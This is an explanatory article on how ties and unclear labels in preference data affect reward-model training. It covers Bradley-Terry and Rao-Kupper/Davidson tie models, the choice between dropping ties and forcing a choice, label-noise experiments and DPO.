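# Tied and unclear labels in preference data for reward models

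## What ties and unclear labels are, and what a reward model does with a label

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses from a language model, together called a preference pair, and marks the better response. The developer uses many thousands of these judgements to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Responses that people would prefer should get higher rewards. The developer then uses the rewards to train the language model further, or to pick the best of several outputs. Lambert's (2026) textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the reward model as a proxy for the real objective, so an error in the rewards becomes an error in what the language model learns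 to produce.

The arrangement is simplest when every pair has a winner, but many pairs have none. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot why the sky is blue, to help explain it to a seven-year-old daughter. Response A explains accurately, in three sentences, that sunlight contains many colours and that air scatters blue light more than red. Response B explains this more loosely but adds an experiment with a torch and a glass of slightly milky water. An annotator might read both twice and still be unable to choose between A's better explanation and B's more enjoyable activity.

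If the annotator decides that A and B are equally good, the verdict is a tie. An "unclear label" is any record without a reliable winner, including ties, "cannot judge" answers, split votes among annotators, and preferences so slight that the same person might reverse them the next day.

### From a label to a change in rewards

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives each item a hidden strength, and an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. Lambert shows that if the strengths are exponentials of the rewards, the chance depends only on the difference between the rewards. Write m for that difference, the margin: the reward of A minus the reward of B. Then

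P(A wins) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

where σ is the logistic function. A margin of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%. A's chance and B's chance always add up to one, which leaves no probability for a tie. (Some extensions of the model give ties a probability of their own.)

Training needs a target as well as a prediction. Let q be 1 if the annotator chose A, 0 if the annotator chose B, and something in between for a less definite record. The cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the prediction fits the target, is

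L = −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(m))

When q = 1, this reduces to −log σ(m), the standard reward-model loss. A tie can be recorded as q = 0.5, and a vote as a fraction. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the probability that people prefer one response, in practice the share of raters who chose it. If seven of ten raters prefer A, q is 0.7.

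What a label does to the rewards depends on the gradient, the slope of the loss as the margin changes. The derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(m)) is −σ(m). Putting these into the loss gives

dL/dm = −q(1 − σ(m)) + (1 − q)σ(m) = σ(m) − q

The gradient is the predicted win probability minus the target. Training moves the margin in the opposite direction, so the margin grows when the prediction falls short of q and shrinks when it overshoots. Suppose the reward model currently gives A a margin of 1 over B, and so predicts that A wins 73% of the time:

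| Record for the pair | Target q | Gradient | Effect on the margin | Margin where the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 1 | −0.27 | grows | never stops, only weakens |
| 7 of 10 raters prefer A | 0.7 | +0.03 | shrinks slightly | 0.85 |
| Tie | 0.5 | +0.23 | shrinks | 0 |
| B wins | 0 | +0.73 | shrinks, then reverses | never stops, only weakens |
| Pair left out | none | 0 | none | no push |

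A tie with a target of 0.5 is therefore different from a missing label. The tie pulls the two rewards together, here about as hard as a win for A would push them apart, while leaving the pair out has no effect on them. The two treatments have the same effect only when the margin is already zero.

The loss is also linear in q, so one record at 0.5 has exactly the same gradient as the average of one win for A and one win for B. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arithmetic at Chatbot Arena, a public site where users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer or declare a draw. The site rates whole models, and each vote shifts their ratings in proportion to the outcome minus the predicted win probability. For a draw, the site applies a win and a loss at once, which narrows the gap between the two ratings.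 The label 0.5 therefore does not show why a pair had no winner, and there can be several quite different reasons.

### Five situations behind a missing winner

The responses may be equal in value, as when a question has one short answer and both models give it. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the questions from 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. This evidence is indirect because no user stated a reason for the draw, but it fits the idea that many draws occur when both models get an easy question right.

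Alternatively, one response is better, but by less than the annotator can detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many votes are needed to detect small differences. If people prefer one option with probability ½ + δ, detecting the preference with 90% reliability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 2.63/δ² votes that name a winner. A true win rate of 56% requires 731 such votes, and a win rate of 51% requires more than 26,000. Lee studies comparisons between models, but the same calculation applies to two responses judged by many people. Lee concludes that an inconclusive result is not evidence of equality, and this applies even more strongly when a single annotator sees no difference.

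The responses may also be good in ways that are hard to compare, as in the sky example. A is more accurate and a child would enjoy B more, but the annotator may have no way to weigh accuracy against enjoyment. Philosophers call two things "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good either.

An annotator may also lack the knowledge to judge. Someone who has never seen the milk experiment cannot tell whether it works, and the choice between A and B may depend on whether it does. A physics teacher could quickly decide, so the lack of a winner comes from the annotator's limited knowledge rather than from the responses.

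Finally, annotators may disagree even when each of them finds the choice easy. If five choose A and five choose B, averaging their labels gives 0.5, the same value as a single tie.

More votes help when the difference between the responses is small, and an expert helps when the annotators lack knowledge. Neither helps when the responses really are equal.

### The small-improvement test

Equality and incomparability are the hardest of these to tell apart, because both leave a well-informed annotator without a preference. Philosophers have a test for the difference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates with Joseph Raz's example of choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a legal career with slightly better pay would be better than the musical one. To most people it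 doesn't seem better, so the original two careers were not equal. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument, and in *The possibility of parity* (2002) she uses it to defend a fourth relation, "on a par", beside better, worse and equal. Versions of the argument about preferences go back to the 1950s.

To apply the test to the sky pair, we tidy one clumsy sentence in A, call the result A+, and check that the annotator prefers A+ to A. We then ask the annotator to compare A+ with B. If A and B were equal, the annotator would have to prefer A+ to B, because anything better than one of two equal responses is also better than the other. If the annotator still can't choose, A and B are not equal, at least in this annotator's view.

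Philosophers disagree about what remains after that. Some hold that the items are comparable and we merely lack the knowledge to rank them. Others, including John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness in the word "better", and Chang's parity is another explanation. The ignorance explanation matters most for someone collecting labels, since an annotator who doubts the milk experiment will still doubt it after a sentence in A is tidied. The test also works only if the annotator notices the edit. A small correction can be obvious when A+ is compared with A but missed when A+ is compared with something as different as B, and then even two equal responses would seem to fail the test.

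*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes two other ways to find incomparability. In some experiments, people may state outright that two options are incomparable. Danan and Ziegelmeyer propose inferring incomparability when someone will pay a small price to postpone the decision, since a person who thought the options equal would have little reason to pay for more time.

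The difference between indifference and incomparability matters for training. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), a paper on university admissions in France, treats indifference as information and incomparability as a lack of it, and notes that a statement of indifference constrains the resulting ranking more. Once training has made the rewards of A and B equal, any response that scores slightly above A also scores slightly above B. That is correct if A and B are equally good, but not if they are incomparable, since a slight improvement on A need not be better than B. A single number per response cannot represent incomparability, so the most a developer can do is avoid training on a false equality.

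### The rule of Christiano and colleagues

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), one of the field's founding papers, made this distinction. It trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. For each pair, the person could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The training target put all its weight on the preferred clip, or half on each if the person called them equal. With the Bradley-Terry cross-entropy loss given above, equal pairs pulled the two clips' predicted rewards together. Pairs that the person couldn't compare were left out of the database, so they had no effect on training.

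Christiano and colleagues separately allowed for careless answers by assuming a 10% chance that the person responded at random. The predicted probability of a win is then 0.9σ(m) + 0.05, which never exceeds 95%, however large the margin m.

They also wrote in a footnote that ties still give the reward model significant information as long as ties are not too common, but they did not test this. The ties came from a simulated judge that stood in for a person in some experiments. Points are rare in some of the Atari games, so two clips often both earned nothing, and the judge then reported indifference.

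The rule's weakness is that it relies on which button the annotator chooses. "Unable to compare" covers both real incomparability and missing knowledge, but this does little harm because neither is a reason to adjust the rewards. "Equal" is more troublesome because it also covers pairs whose differences a person could not see in two seconds of film.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who provide preference data for AI alignment are generally forced to choose between two options and cannot call them incomparable, and concludes that the procedure is "flawed from the start". The objection is reasonable for forced-choice formats but too sweeping as history, because the 2017 procedure did let people call two options incomparable.

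### How often ties occur

How often ties occur depends heavily on who counts them and how. Lee looked at pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 votes that picked a winner. The median tie rate across these pairs was 11.4%, and a tenth of the pairs had rates above 22.9%. Among nearly even pairs, with win rates between 40% and 60%, the median was 21.1%. That median is probably based on only a few pairs, since only 6 of the 34 pairs in Lee's main analysis were that close.

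Tang and colleagues found far more draws, roughly 30–40% of the votes in three datasets from the same site. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a draw, since some arenas have a separate button for "both bad". They also found that across 106,000 votes, the draw rate stayed almost flat as the gap between the models' ratings widened, dipping only slightly in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps. Lee measured closeness by head-to-head results, while Tang and colleagues used overall ratings, so the link between close models and draws is plausible but not settled.

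The form of the question also affects the tie rate. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers judge how well replies to worries about vaccines drew on an opinion the reader already held. Some workers scored each reply separately from 1 to 5. Others saw two replies together and picked A, B or "equal". Preferences inferred from the separate scores were tied 19.5% of the time, compared with 8.5% when workers compared replies directly. Agreement between workers was also lower with separate scores (44.2% against 57.3%), which Stureborg and colleagues partly attributed to the extra ties.

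When ratings are converted into preference labels, two replies that both earn a 4 become "equal", even if the worker would have preferred one of them on seeing both. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) converts ratings this way, into "response 1", "response 2" or "equal", to check them against direct rankings. Some of the ties in converted data therefore result from the coarse rating scale rather than from a worker judging the two replies equal.

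The comparison format can raise or lower the rate of ties much further. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no middle, on which ties cannot occur. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares answers to legal questions on four criteria, in order: whether the model should have answered at all, faithfulness to the source text, correctness, and completeness. The first criterion on which the answers differ decides the winner. If the source text does not contain the answer, only the decision to abstain counts, so two abstentions always tie. The rule produced a winner in 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons, about a third, and the project discarded the rest.

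### Rationales

Some projects ask annotators for a label and a rationale, which is a free-text statement, usually short, of why one response is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open preference dataset, limits annotators to one or two sentences, and its rationales average 215 characters. Its predecessor, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), set no such limit, and its rationales average 483 characters. A language model sorted the earlier dataset's rationales by what they mention. It found that 90.1% cite qualities close to helpfulness, 5.9% cite style, and 1.4% cite agreement with the user. *HelpSteer2-Preference* attributes the low figure for style to its instructions to annotators, though style may also have swayed annotators who didn't mention it.

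A written rationale for an unclear label may restore information that the number 0.5 leaves out. Suppose three annotators each mark the sky pair as a tie. The first writes that both answers are right and a child would follow either. The second likes the experiment but has no idea whether it works. The third finds A more accurate and B more fun, and cannot weigh one against the other. Only the first comment supports a target of 0.5. The second calls for a physics teacher to check the experiment, and a pair that an annotator could not compare, as in the third, would have been left out of the 2017 database. This assumes that the annotators wrote down their actual reasons and did not make up plausible ones afterwards.

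## The case for dropping ties or forcing a choice

Many developers do not try to find out why a pair has no winner. Some drop every unclear pair from training. Others give annotators no tie button and record whichever response they pick. Both practices are convenient, and there are also good arguments for them.

### Why leave ties out

A reward model has to rank responses, and a tie doesn't show which of two responses should rank higher. Dropping tied pairs also avoids the risk of training the model to treat two responses as equal when one is better, and the developer doesn't need to know why a pair was tied. Christiano and colleagues dropped incomparable pairs, and this argument extends their rule to all ties, although the developer loses the money spent on those labels.

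Dropping ties also loses nothing when the aim is only to learn which option people prefer. Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B, and 45 prefer A, 30 prefer B and 25 call a tie. Without the ties, A has 45 of 75 votes, which is 7.5 more than an even split. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, A has 57.5 of 100 votes, which is also 7.5 more than an even split. Chance variation is about 4.3 votes in both cases, because the half-votes add none, so the evidence for A is equally strong. Lee overstates the difference in reporting that, for model pairs near the close end of the range, counting ties as half-votes raises the number of judgements needed from 186 to 300. The 186 excludes ties, and the formula behind the 300 assumes that half-votes vary as much as whole ones.

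Several developers filter their data in this way. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its open models, describes a form with no tie option and four grades, on which annotators marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. Meta trained on the top two grades and discarded pairs with similar responses, both for its reward model and for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Annotators could also edit the chosen response to improve it, which gave some prompts a third response ranked above the other two.

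More recent projects also discard unclear pairs:

- Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* collects three to five annotations per pair and keeps the three that agree most. It excludes the pair if even those three differ by more than two points. Some of the remaining pairs average out to zero because annotators leaned slightly in opposite directions. Nvidia publishes these pairs but does not train its reward models on them.
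- *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on personal information about them. Its 821 usable judgements included 148 ties and 673 preferences, and its authors built their reward model from only the 291 clearest preferences.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) object in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Llama 3's filtering wastes samples that took annotators extra time to grade.

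The most direct evidence for dropping ties comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. For each sentence in a translation dataset, they had a language model write 32 translations and scored each one automatically against a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They trained some models with DPO on the clear pairs alone and others on both kinds. They ran a similar comparison on summaries of online posts, where about 15% of the pairs counted as tied. In both tasks, the best models were trained on the clear pairs alone, even though adding the tied pairs meant more training data. However, models trained with the tied pairs stayed closer to the model they started from, which can help developers who want to limit how much training changes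 a model.

This result is stronger evidence against forcing a choice than against recording ties, because every tied pair in these DPO runs still had a named winner. In the translation data, for example, the winner was whichever translation scored very slightly higher. The models therefore learned from forced choices between nearly equal responses, and no pair had a target of 0.5.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) compared dropping ties with training on them at 0.5. Its models learn to predict the next state of small puzzle games. A program compares two predictions with the truth and labels the more accurate one as preferred, or declares a tie when both are equally wrong. Across three games, with 10,000 labels and five runs per setting, neither treatment was consistently better, even though the ties were exact, which should have favoured including them. In Sokoban,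 a box-pushing puzzle, including ties reduced the error from 0.115 to 0.086 under ordinary training but raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 under *RENEW*'s own method. Most differences fell within the margin of error. Bhamidipaty and colleagues still dropped ties by default, to avoid pushing the model in an uninformative way. The experiment involved no human annotators and no language model, so it is weak evidence about reward models for chatbots.

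### How forced votes add up

Forcing a choice can reveal a preference across many people even when it is too small for one person to report reliably. Suppose 55% of people would lean towards response A if they had to choose. The expected result of 100 forced votes is 55 to 45, which is weak evidence of a preference because an evenly divided population would produce a split at least that uneven about 37% of the time. By Lee's formula, a 90% chance of detecting the preference takes about 1,050 votes. The expected result is then roughly 578 to 472, and an evenly divided population would produce a gap at least that large only about once in a thousand times.

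A tie button could hide a majority's preference. Suppose that of every 100 people, 55 favour A, most of them only slightly, and 45 favour B and tend to feel more strongly. If 20 of A's supporters and 10 of B's choose "tie", the count is 35 to 35. Collecting more votes will not reveal A's lead, because A's supporters choose "tie" more often than B's.

But a tie button can make the preference easier to detect. Suppose instead that 40 of every 100 people have no leaning, while 35 favour A and 25 favour B. Forcing a choice makes the 40 guess, which adds about 20 votes to each side and again produces 55 to 45. With a tie button, A wins 35 of the 60 remaining votes, or 58%. Detecting that lead takes about 380 votes for A or B, which requires about 630 annotators, compared with 1,050 when a choice is forced. Forcing a choice is therefore better when people who would choose "tie" have a leaning,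 and worse when they don't.

Small differences are common enough to matter. Lee examined 66 pairs of models on BigCodeArena, a site where people compare programs written by AI, and found that 41% had win rates between 40% and 60%. The share was 14% among 5,016 comparisons of AI-generated images.

Developers rarely buy a thousand votes on one pair, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* collects at most five. But a reward model can combine evidence from many similar pairs. Suppose a dataset has a thousand science questions from parents, each with one answer that is more accurate and another that adds an activity, like the sky pair. If 55% of the forced choices favour the activity, training pushes the average margin towards log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The reward model can learn this small preference even if no annotator has a firm view.

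Pooling votes works only if the annotators' errors are largely independent. If the page layout makes one response look better, that affects every vote, and collecting more votes will not remove the effect. Lee calculates that with a correlation of 0.0001 between votes, the number needed for a 55% preference rises from 1,050 to about 1,170. With a correlation of 0.001, no number is enough, because even an unlimited supply of votes contains no more information than 1,000 independent ones. Lee found almost no correlation among votes on the same prompt in Chatbot Arena, but nearly every prompt there had only one vote per pair of models, so any correlation would have been hard to detect.

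### Easy ties and unstable preferences

Another reason to force a choice is that annotators paid per task can save time by choosing "tie" instead of comparing two long answers. Without a tie button, they must at least guess, and a careful annotator may notice a real difference while looking for a reason to choose.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence for dropping ties or forcing a choice in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. They asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to compare pairs of paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique, with the options A wins, tie and B wins. The specialists' share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that too many ties obscure real differences in quality.

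The correlation could also arise because a specialist who declares many ties leaves fewer wins and losses for building a ranking. That ranking is likely to be noisier and further from the consensus, even if every tie is honest. The correlation comes from only 15 people, and nobody tested whether removing the tie button would have improved their agreement.

A forced-choice form can also ask how strong the preference is. Llama 3's annotators had to pick a winner, but they could rate it as only marginally better. Developers can then discard these marginal preferences or pool them across many pairs. If an annotator marks a tie instead, the developer cannot recover any slight leaning the annotator had.

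The value of weak grades depends on whether people would give the same answer again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten annotators judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

| First judgement | Same response preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
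| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* treats the lower rate as a reason to set slight preferences aside. But with only 29 slight preferences, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 75%, so the gap between the grades is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues' specialists were more consistent, repeating between 78.3% and 93.3% of their judgements, though they saw pairs again after as few as ten others.

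Slight preferences can still be useful with a repeat rate of 58.6%. Suppose each person has a stable leaning on a pair and reports it correctly with probability p, independently each time. Two answers then match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.586 gives p of about 0.71, compared with 0.85 for strong preferences. A slight preference would then match the person's leaning about seven times in ten, which makes a single label unreliable but a thousand labels informative together. The same figures can therefore support dropping slight preferences when data are scarce, or keeping them when there are enough to pool.

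### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Forcing a choice produces some wrong labels, so the harm it does depends on how much those labels degrade reward models. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic with 160,800 training pairs. Wu swapped the winner and loser in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs, chosen at random, then trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion).

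The general pattern follows from the loss function. If a share s of labels is reversed at random, similar pairs in which A should always win have an average target of 1 − s. The reward margin then stops growing at log((1 − s)/s), which is positive as long as s is below 50%. The table compares this calculation with the fall in DeBERTa's accuracy. Accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs on which the model gave the higher reward to the response annotators preferred.

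| Labels reversed | Average target for a clear win | Margin where the push stops | Measured fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.85 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 17.4 points |

As more labels were reversed, the measured margins shrank much sooner than accuracy fell. Wu estimates that DeBERTa's average margin halves when 16.3% of labels are reversed, and Gemma's when 32.6% are. DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% reversed, and fell to chance only at 50%. This supports forced choice to some extent, since a reward model can be trained on many random errors and still usually rank responses correctly. Forcing a choice, like dropping ties, can also distort the size of the margin, but this matters less to anyone who uses only the ranking.

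Accuracy hides some of the damage. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. That figure rose to 20.4% with 30% reversed and 43.7% with 50%. Many of these changes cancel out in the accuracy score because some introduce errors and others correct them.

Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of several responses, a method called best-of-N. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and the clean reward model scored that choice. Choosing with the clean model raised the average score by 0.335 over a random response. The gain shrank as Wu reversed more labels, and at 50% it was about zero. Even the model trained on 50% reversals gave its own choices higher scores as the number of responses increased, so a developer looking only at those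 scores would see apparent progress. The clean model's scores are also imperfect, since it was trained on the same dataset, whose original labels contain errors.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of ties, Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, but chose either the pairs with the lowest margins or those with the highest. Reversing the low-margin pairs changed DeBERTa's choice on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as reversing half the dataset at random. Reversing the high-margin pairs changed 23%. Gemma showed the same pattern. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. If so, correct labels on close pairs would be especially valuable, which also counts against dropping them.

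The experiment is much harsher than asking annotators to guess on ties. If 55% of people lean towards A in a group of close pairs, honest forced choices give an average target of 0.55, and random guesses give 0.5, the same as recording every pair as a tie. Reversing every label gives 0.45, which teaches the reward model the opposite of what people prefer. Guessing on 30% of the pairs would reverse about half of those labels, or 15% of the dataset, and the errors would have no consistent direction.

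Wu's 40% figure is therefore a warning about systematic errors on close pairs, such as always picking the longer response when the choice is difficult. Letting annotators decline to choose can limit such errors. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a human check of AI answers in which annotators could choose "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge". They were instructed to put correctness first, to consider length, fluency and formatting only when the answers were otherwise equal, and not to force a preference between equivalent answers. Without the tie option, they would have had little except length, fluency and formatting to help them choose between two equally correct answers.

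## The case for recording ties and modelling them

An annotator who marks a tie has compared two responses and found no difference large enough to choose between them. Dropping the pair discards that finding, and forcing a choice replaces it with a guess. In a 1967 paper that Chen and colleagues quote, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper complained that a model that doesn't allow ties leaves some of the judges' information unused. The alternative is to record ties and account for them in the training loss.

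### Training with a target of 0.5

The simplest method keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and sets the target q to 0.5. The loss for a tied pair is then

L = −½ log σ(m) − ½ log(1 − σ(m))

Since −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) and −log(1 − σ(m)) = log(1 + e^m), this becomes

L = ½ log[(1 + e^(−m))(1 + e^m)] = ½ log(2 + e^m + e^(−m))

The expression in the last bracket is the square of e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2), so

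L = log(e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2)) = log(2 cosh(m/2))

The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, is lowest at zero and symmetric around it, so the loss is lowest when the margin m is zero, where it equals log 2, or 0.69. It rises to 0.81 at a margin of 1 or −1, and to 2.02 at 4 or −4. Near zero the loss is close to log 2 + m²/8, so its gradient grows roughly in proportion to the margin. Far from zero the gradient levels off at ½ in size, which stops one badly misjudged pair from dominating training.

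This method is easy to add to existing code, but the underlying model still assigns ties a probability of zero. Because it does not represent when annotators declare ties, it cannot learn from how often they do.

### Two models with room for ties

Rao and Kupper assume that an annotator's perception is limited. The annotator senses the margin plus some random error, and names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α. If the error follows the logistic distribution, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model, then

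P(A wins) = σ(m − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−m − α)

and a tie takes the remaining probability. With θ = e^α, two equal responses tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1).

Roger Davidson's model, from 1970, assumes nothing about perception. It starts from Duncan Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of A beating B always equal the ratio of their strengths. The Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule. Davidson adds a second requirement, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, meaning the square root of their product. This makes it proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths as well. In terms of the margin,

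P(A wins) = e^(m/2) / D

P(tie) = 2ν / D

P(B wins) = e^(−m/2) / D

where D = e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2) + 2ν. The parameter ν controls how common ties are, and two equal responses tie with probability ν/(1 + ν).

Both models reduce to Bradley-Terry when ties are impossible (θ = 1 or ν = 0), and ties become rarer in both as the margin grows.

### How each shortcut distorts the margin

Suppose equal responses tie one time in three, which requires θ = 2 in the Rao-Kupper model and ν = 0.5 in Davidson's. If A's true margin over B is 1, the models predict:

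| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 0.576 | 0.269 | 0.155 |
| Davidson | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Suppose a developer collects many such judgements and fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which sets the margin to the logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's wins. If annotators must choose and flip a coin whenever they would have called a tie, A and B each gain half of the ties. Under Rao-Kupper, A then wins 0.576 + 0.134 = 0.710 of the comparisons, and the fitted margin is log(0.710/0.290), or 0.90. Under Davidson, A wins 0.660 of them and the margin is 0.66.

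If the developer drops the ties instead, the fitted margin under Rao-Kupper is log(0.576/0.155), or 1.31. Under Davidson it is log(0.506/0.186), which is exactly 1 before rounding. The same calculation for a true margin of 4 shows how the distortion changes with size:

| Model that generated the judgements | True margin | Fitted with coin-flips | Fitted with ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 1 | 0.90 | 1.31 |
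| Rao-Kupper | 4 | 3.78 | 4.67 |
| Davidson | 1 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Davidson | 4 | 2.52 | 4.00 |

Coin-flip labels shrink the margin under both models. Using a target of 0.5 instead removes the randomness of the guesses but shrinks the margin by the same amount, because 0.5 is the average of a coin-flip.

Dropping ties does no harm if Davidson's model is right, because the odds of A beating B don't depend on how many ties there are. If the Rao-Kupper model is right, dropping them makes the better response, A, look stronger than it is. An annotator has to misperceive the pair badly before B seems better by more than α, so the threshold turns a larger share of B's wins than of A's into ties.

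None of these distortions changes which response ranks higher. But under the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties inflates a margin of 1 by 31% and a margin of 4 by only 17%. Developers could easily correct a uniform distortion by adjusting how strongly the rewards steer the language model, but no single adjustment corrects both of these margins.

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson tie models both recover the true margin when fitted properly. At a margin of 1, a tie pulls the rewards together with a gradient of 0.42 under Rao-Kupper and 0.16 under Davidson, compared with 0.23 for the 0.5 target. Wins for A also push the rewards apart harder than in Bradley-Terry, and the pushes and pulls cancel out at the true margin.

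There is little evidence about whether the Rao-Kupper or the Davidson model describes real annotators. Both predict fewer ties at larger margins, but the fall is much steeper under Rao-Kupper. If a third of judgements are ties at a margin of 0, Rao-Kupper predicts under 3% at a margin of 4, while Davidson predicts 12%. On Chatbot Arena, Lee found a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate for a pair of language models and the size of the gap between them, which is consistent with both tie models. Tang and colleagues measured a nearly flat draw rate on the same site, which neither tie model predicts.

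### Graded preferences

Developers can also treat a tie as one grade on a scale. A developer who wants to keep Llama 3's "slightly better" and "marginally better" labels could give each grade its own target q, such as 0.9 for "significantly better", 0.6 for "marginally better" and 0.5 for a tie. Training then pushes the margin towards log(q/(1 − q)), which is 2.20 for "significantly better" and 0.41 for "marginally better".

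Graded labels give correct margins if their average over annotators equals the true probability that response A wins. They are then also less noisy than forced choices. If A would win 60% of the time, forced choices are ones and zeros with a standard deviation of 0.49. Annotators who alternate between labels of 0.5 and 0.7 give the same average with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The averaging condition also explains why the 0.5 target failed in the worked example. Bradley-Terry requires an average target of 0.731 for a margin of 1, but the targets averaged 0.710 for the Rao-Kupper annotators and 0.660 for the Davidson annotators. The numbers a developer assigns to other grades may not do better, because one annotator's "slightly better" may be another's "much better".

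Grades appear to carry information about preference strength. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data by hiding one annotator's judgement and comparing it with the others. The stronger the other annotators' preferences were, the more likely the hidden annotator was to favour the same response. The test kept only cases in which the other annotators all favoured the same response, so it left out the most contested pairs. The result is consistent with a threshold model like Rao and Kupper's, but also with other explanations.

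### What a tie does in DPO

Most experiments with tie models use DPO, where a tie has a slightly different role. It treats the language model's own changes as rewards, so that the margin between A and B is

m = β [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives a response, π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and β is a constant. A margin of zero means the odds of writing A rather than B haven't changed. If the starting model was four times as likely to write A as B, training on a tie with DPO pushes the model to keep that ratio.

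Before training, π and π₀ are identical and every margin is zero, so a tied pair has no effect. Once other pairs move its margin away from zero, the tied pair pulls it back. Ties in DPO therefore mainly limit the changes that other pairs cause. This is fairly safe even when an annotator has called two incomparable responses "equal", because it mostly preserves the model's existing behaviour.

### Experiments on dialogue data

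Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derived the coin-flip distortion for the Rao-Kupper model and proved that it never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. They first tested the theory on artificial data with a known reward function. A reward model trained with the tie model estimated the true margins more accurately than one trained with Bradley-Terry, by an average of 0.021 at θ = 2 and 0.035 at θ = 10.

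Their next experiment tried to correct the margins on HH-RLHF, whose labels are forced choices. They trained Pythia-160M, a very small language model, with DPO and with a corrected version:

| θ | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 53.3% |
| 2 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 60.4% |
| 10 | 59.6% |

With the larger Pythia-2.8B and θ = 5, the corrected model's responses beat ordinary DPO's in 55.8% of comparisons judged by Llama 3 70B and 53.7% of those judged by Qwen2 72B, excluding comparisons the judges called ties.

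These gains are weak evidence that the correction fixes the margins. All four accuracies are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that the test used only about 240 pairs. With so few pairs, chance alone shifts an accuracy by roughly three points. The correction also seems to work in the wrong direction, because it enlarges the model's margin before computing the loss, so training settles on a smaller margin. In the worked example with θ = 2, the fitted margin would fall from 0.90 to 0.80 instead of returning to 1. The gains may come from something else, such as the altered loss's heavier penalty on pairs the model ranks wrongly.

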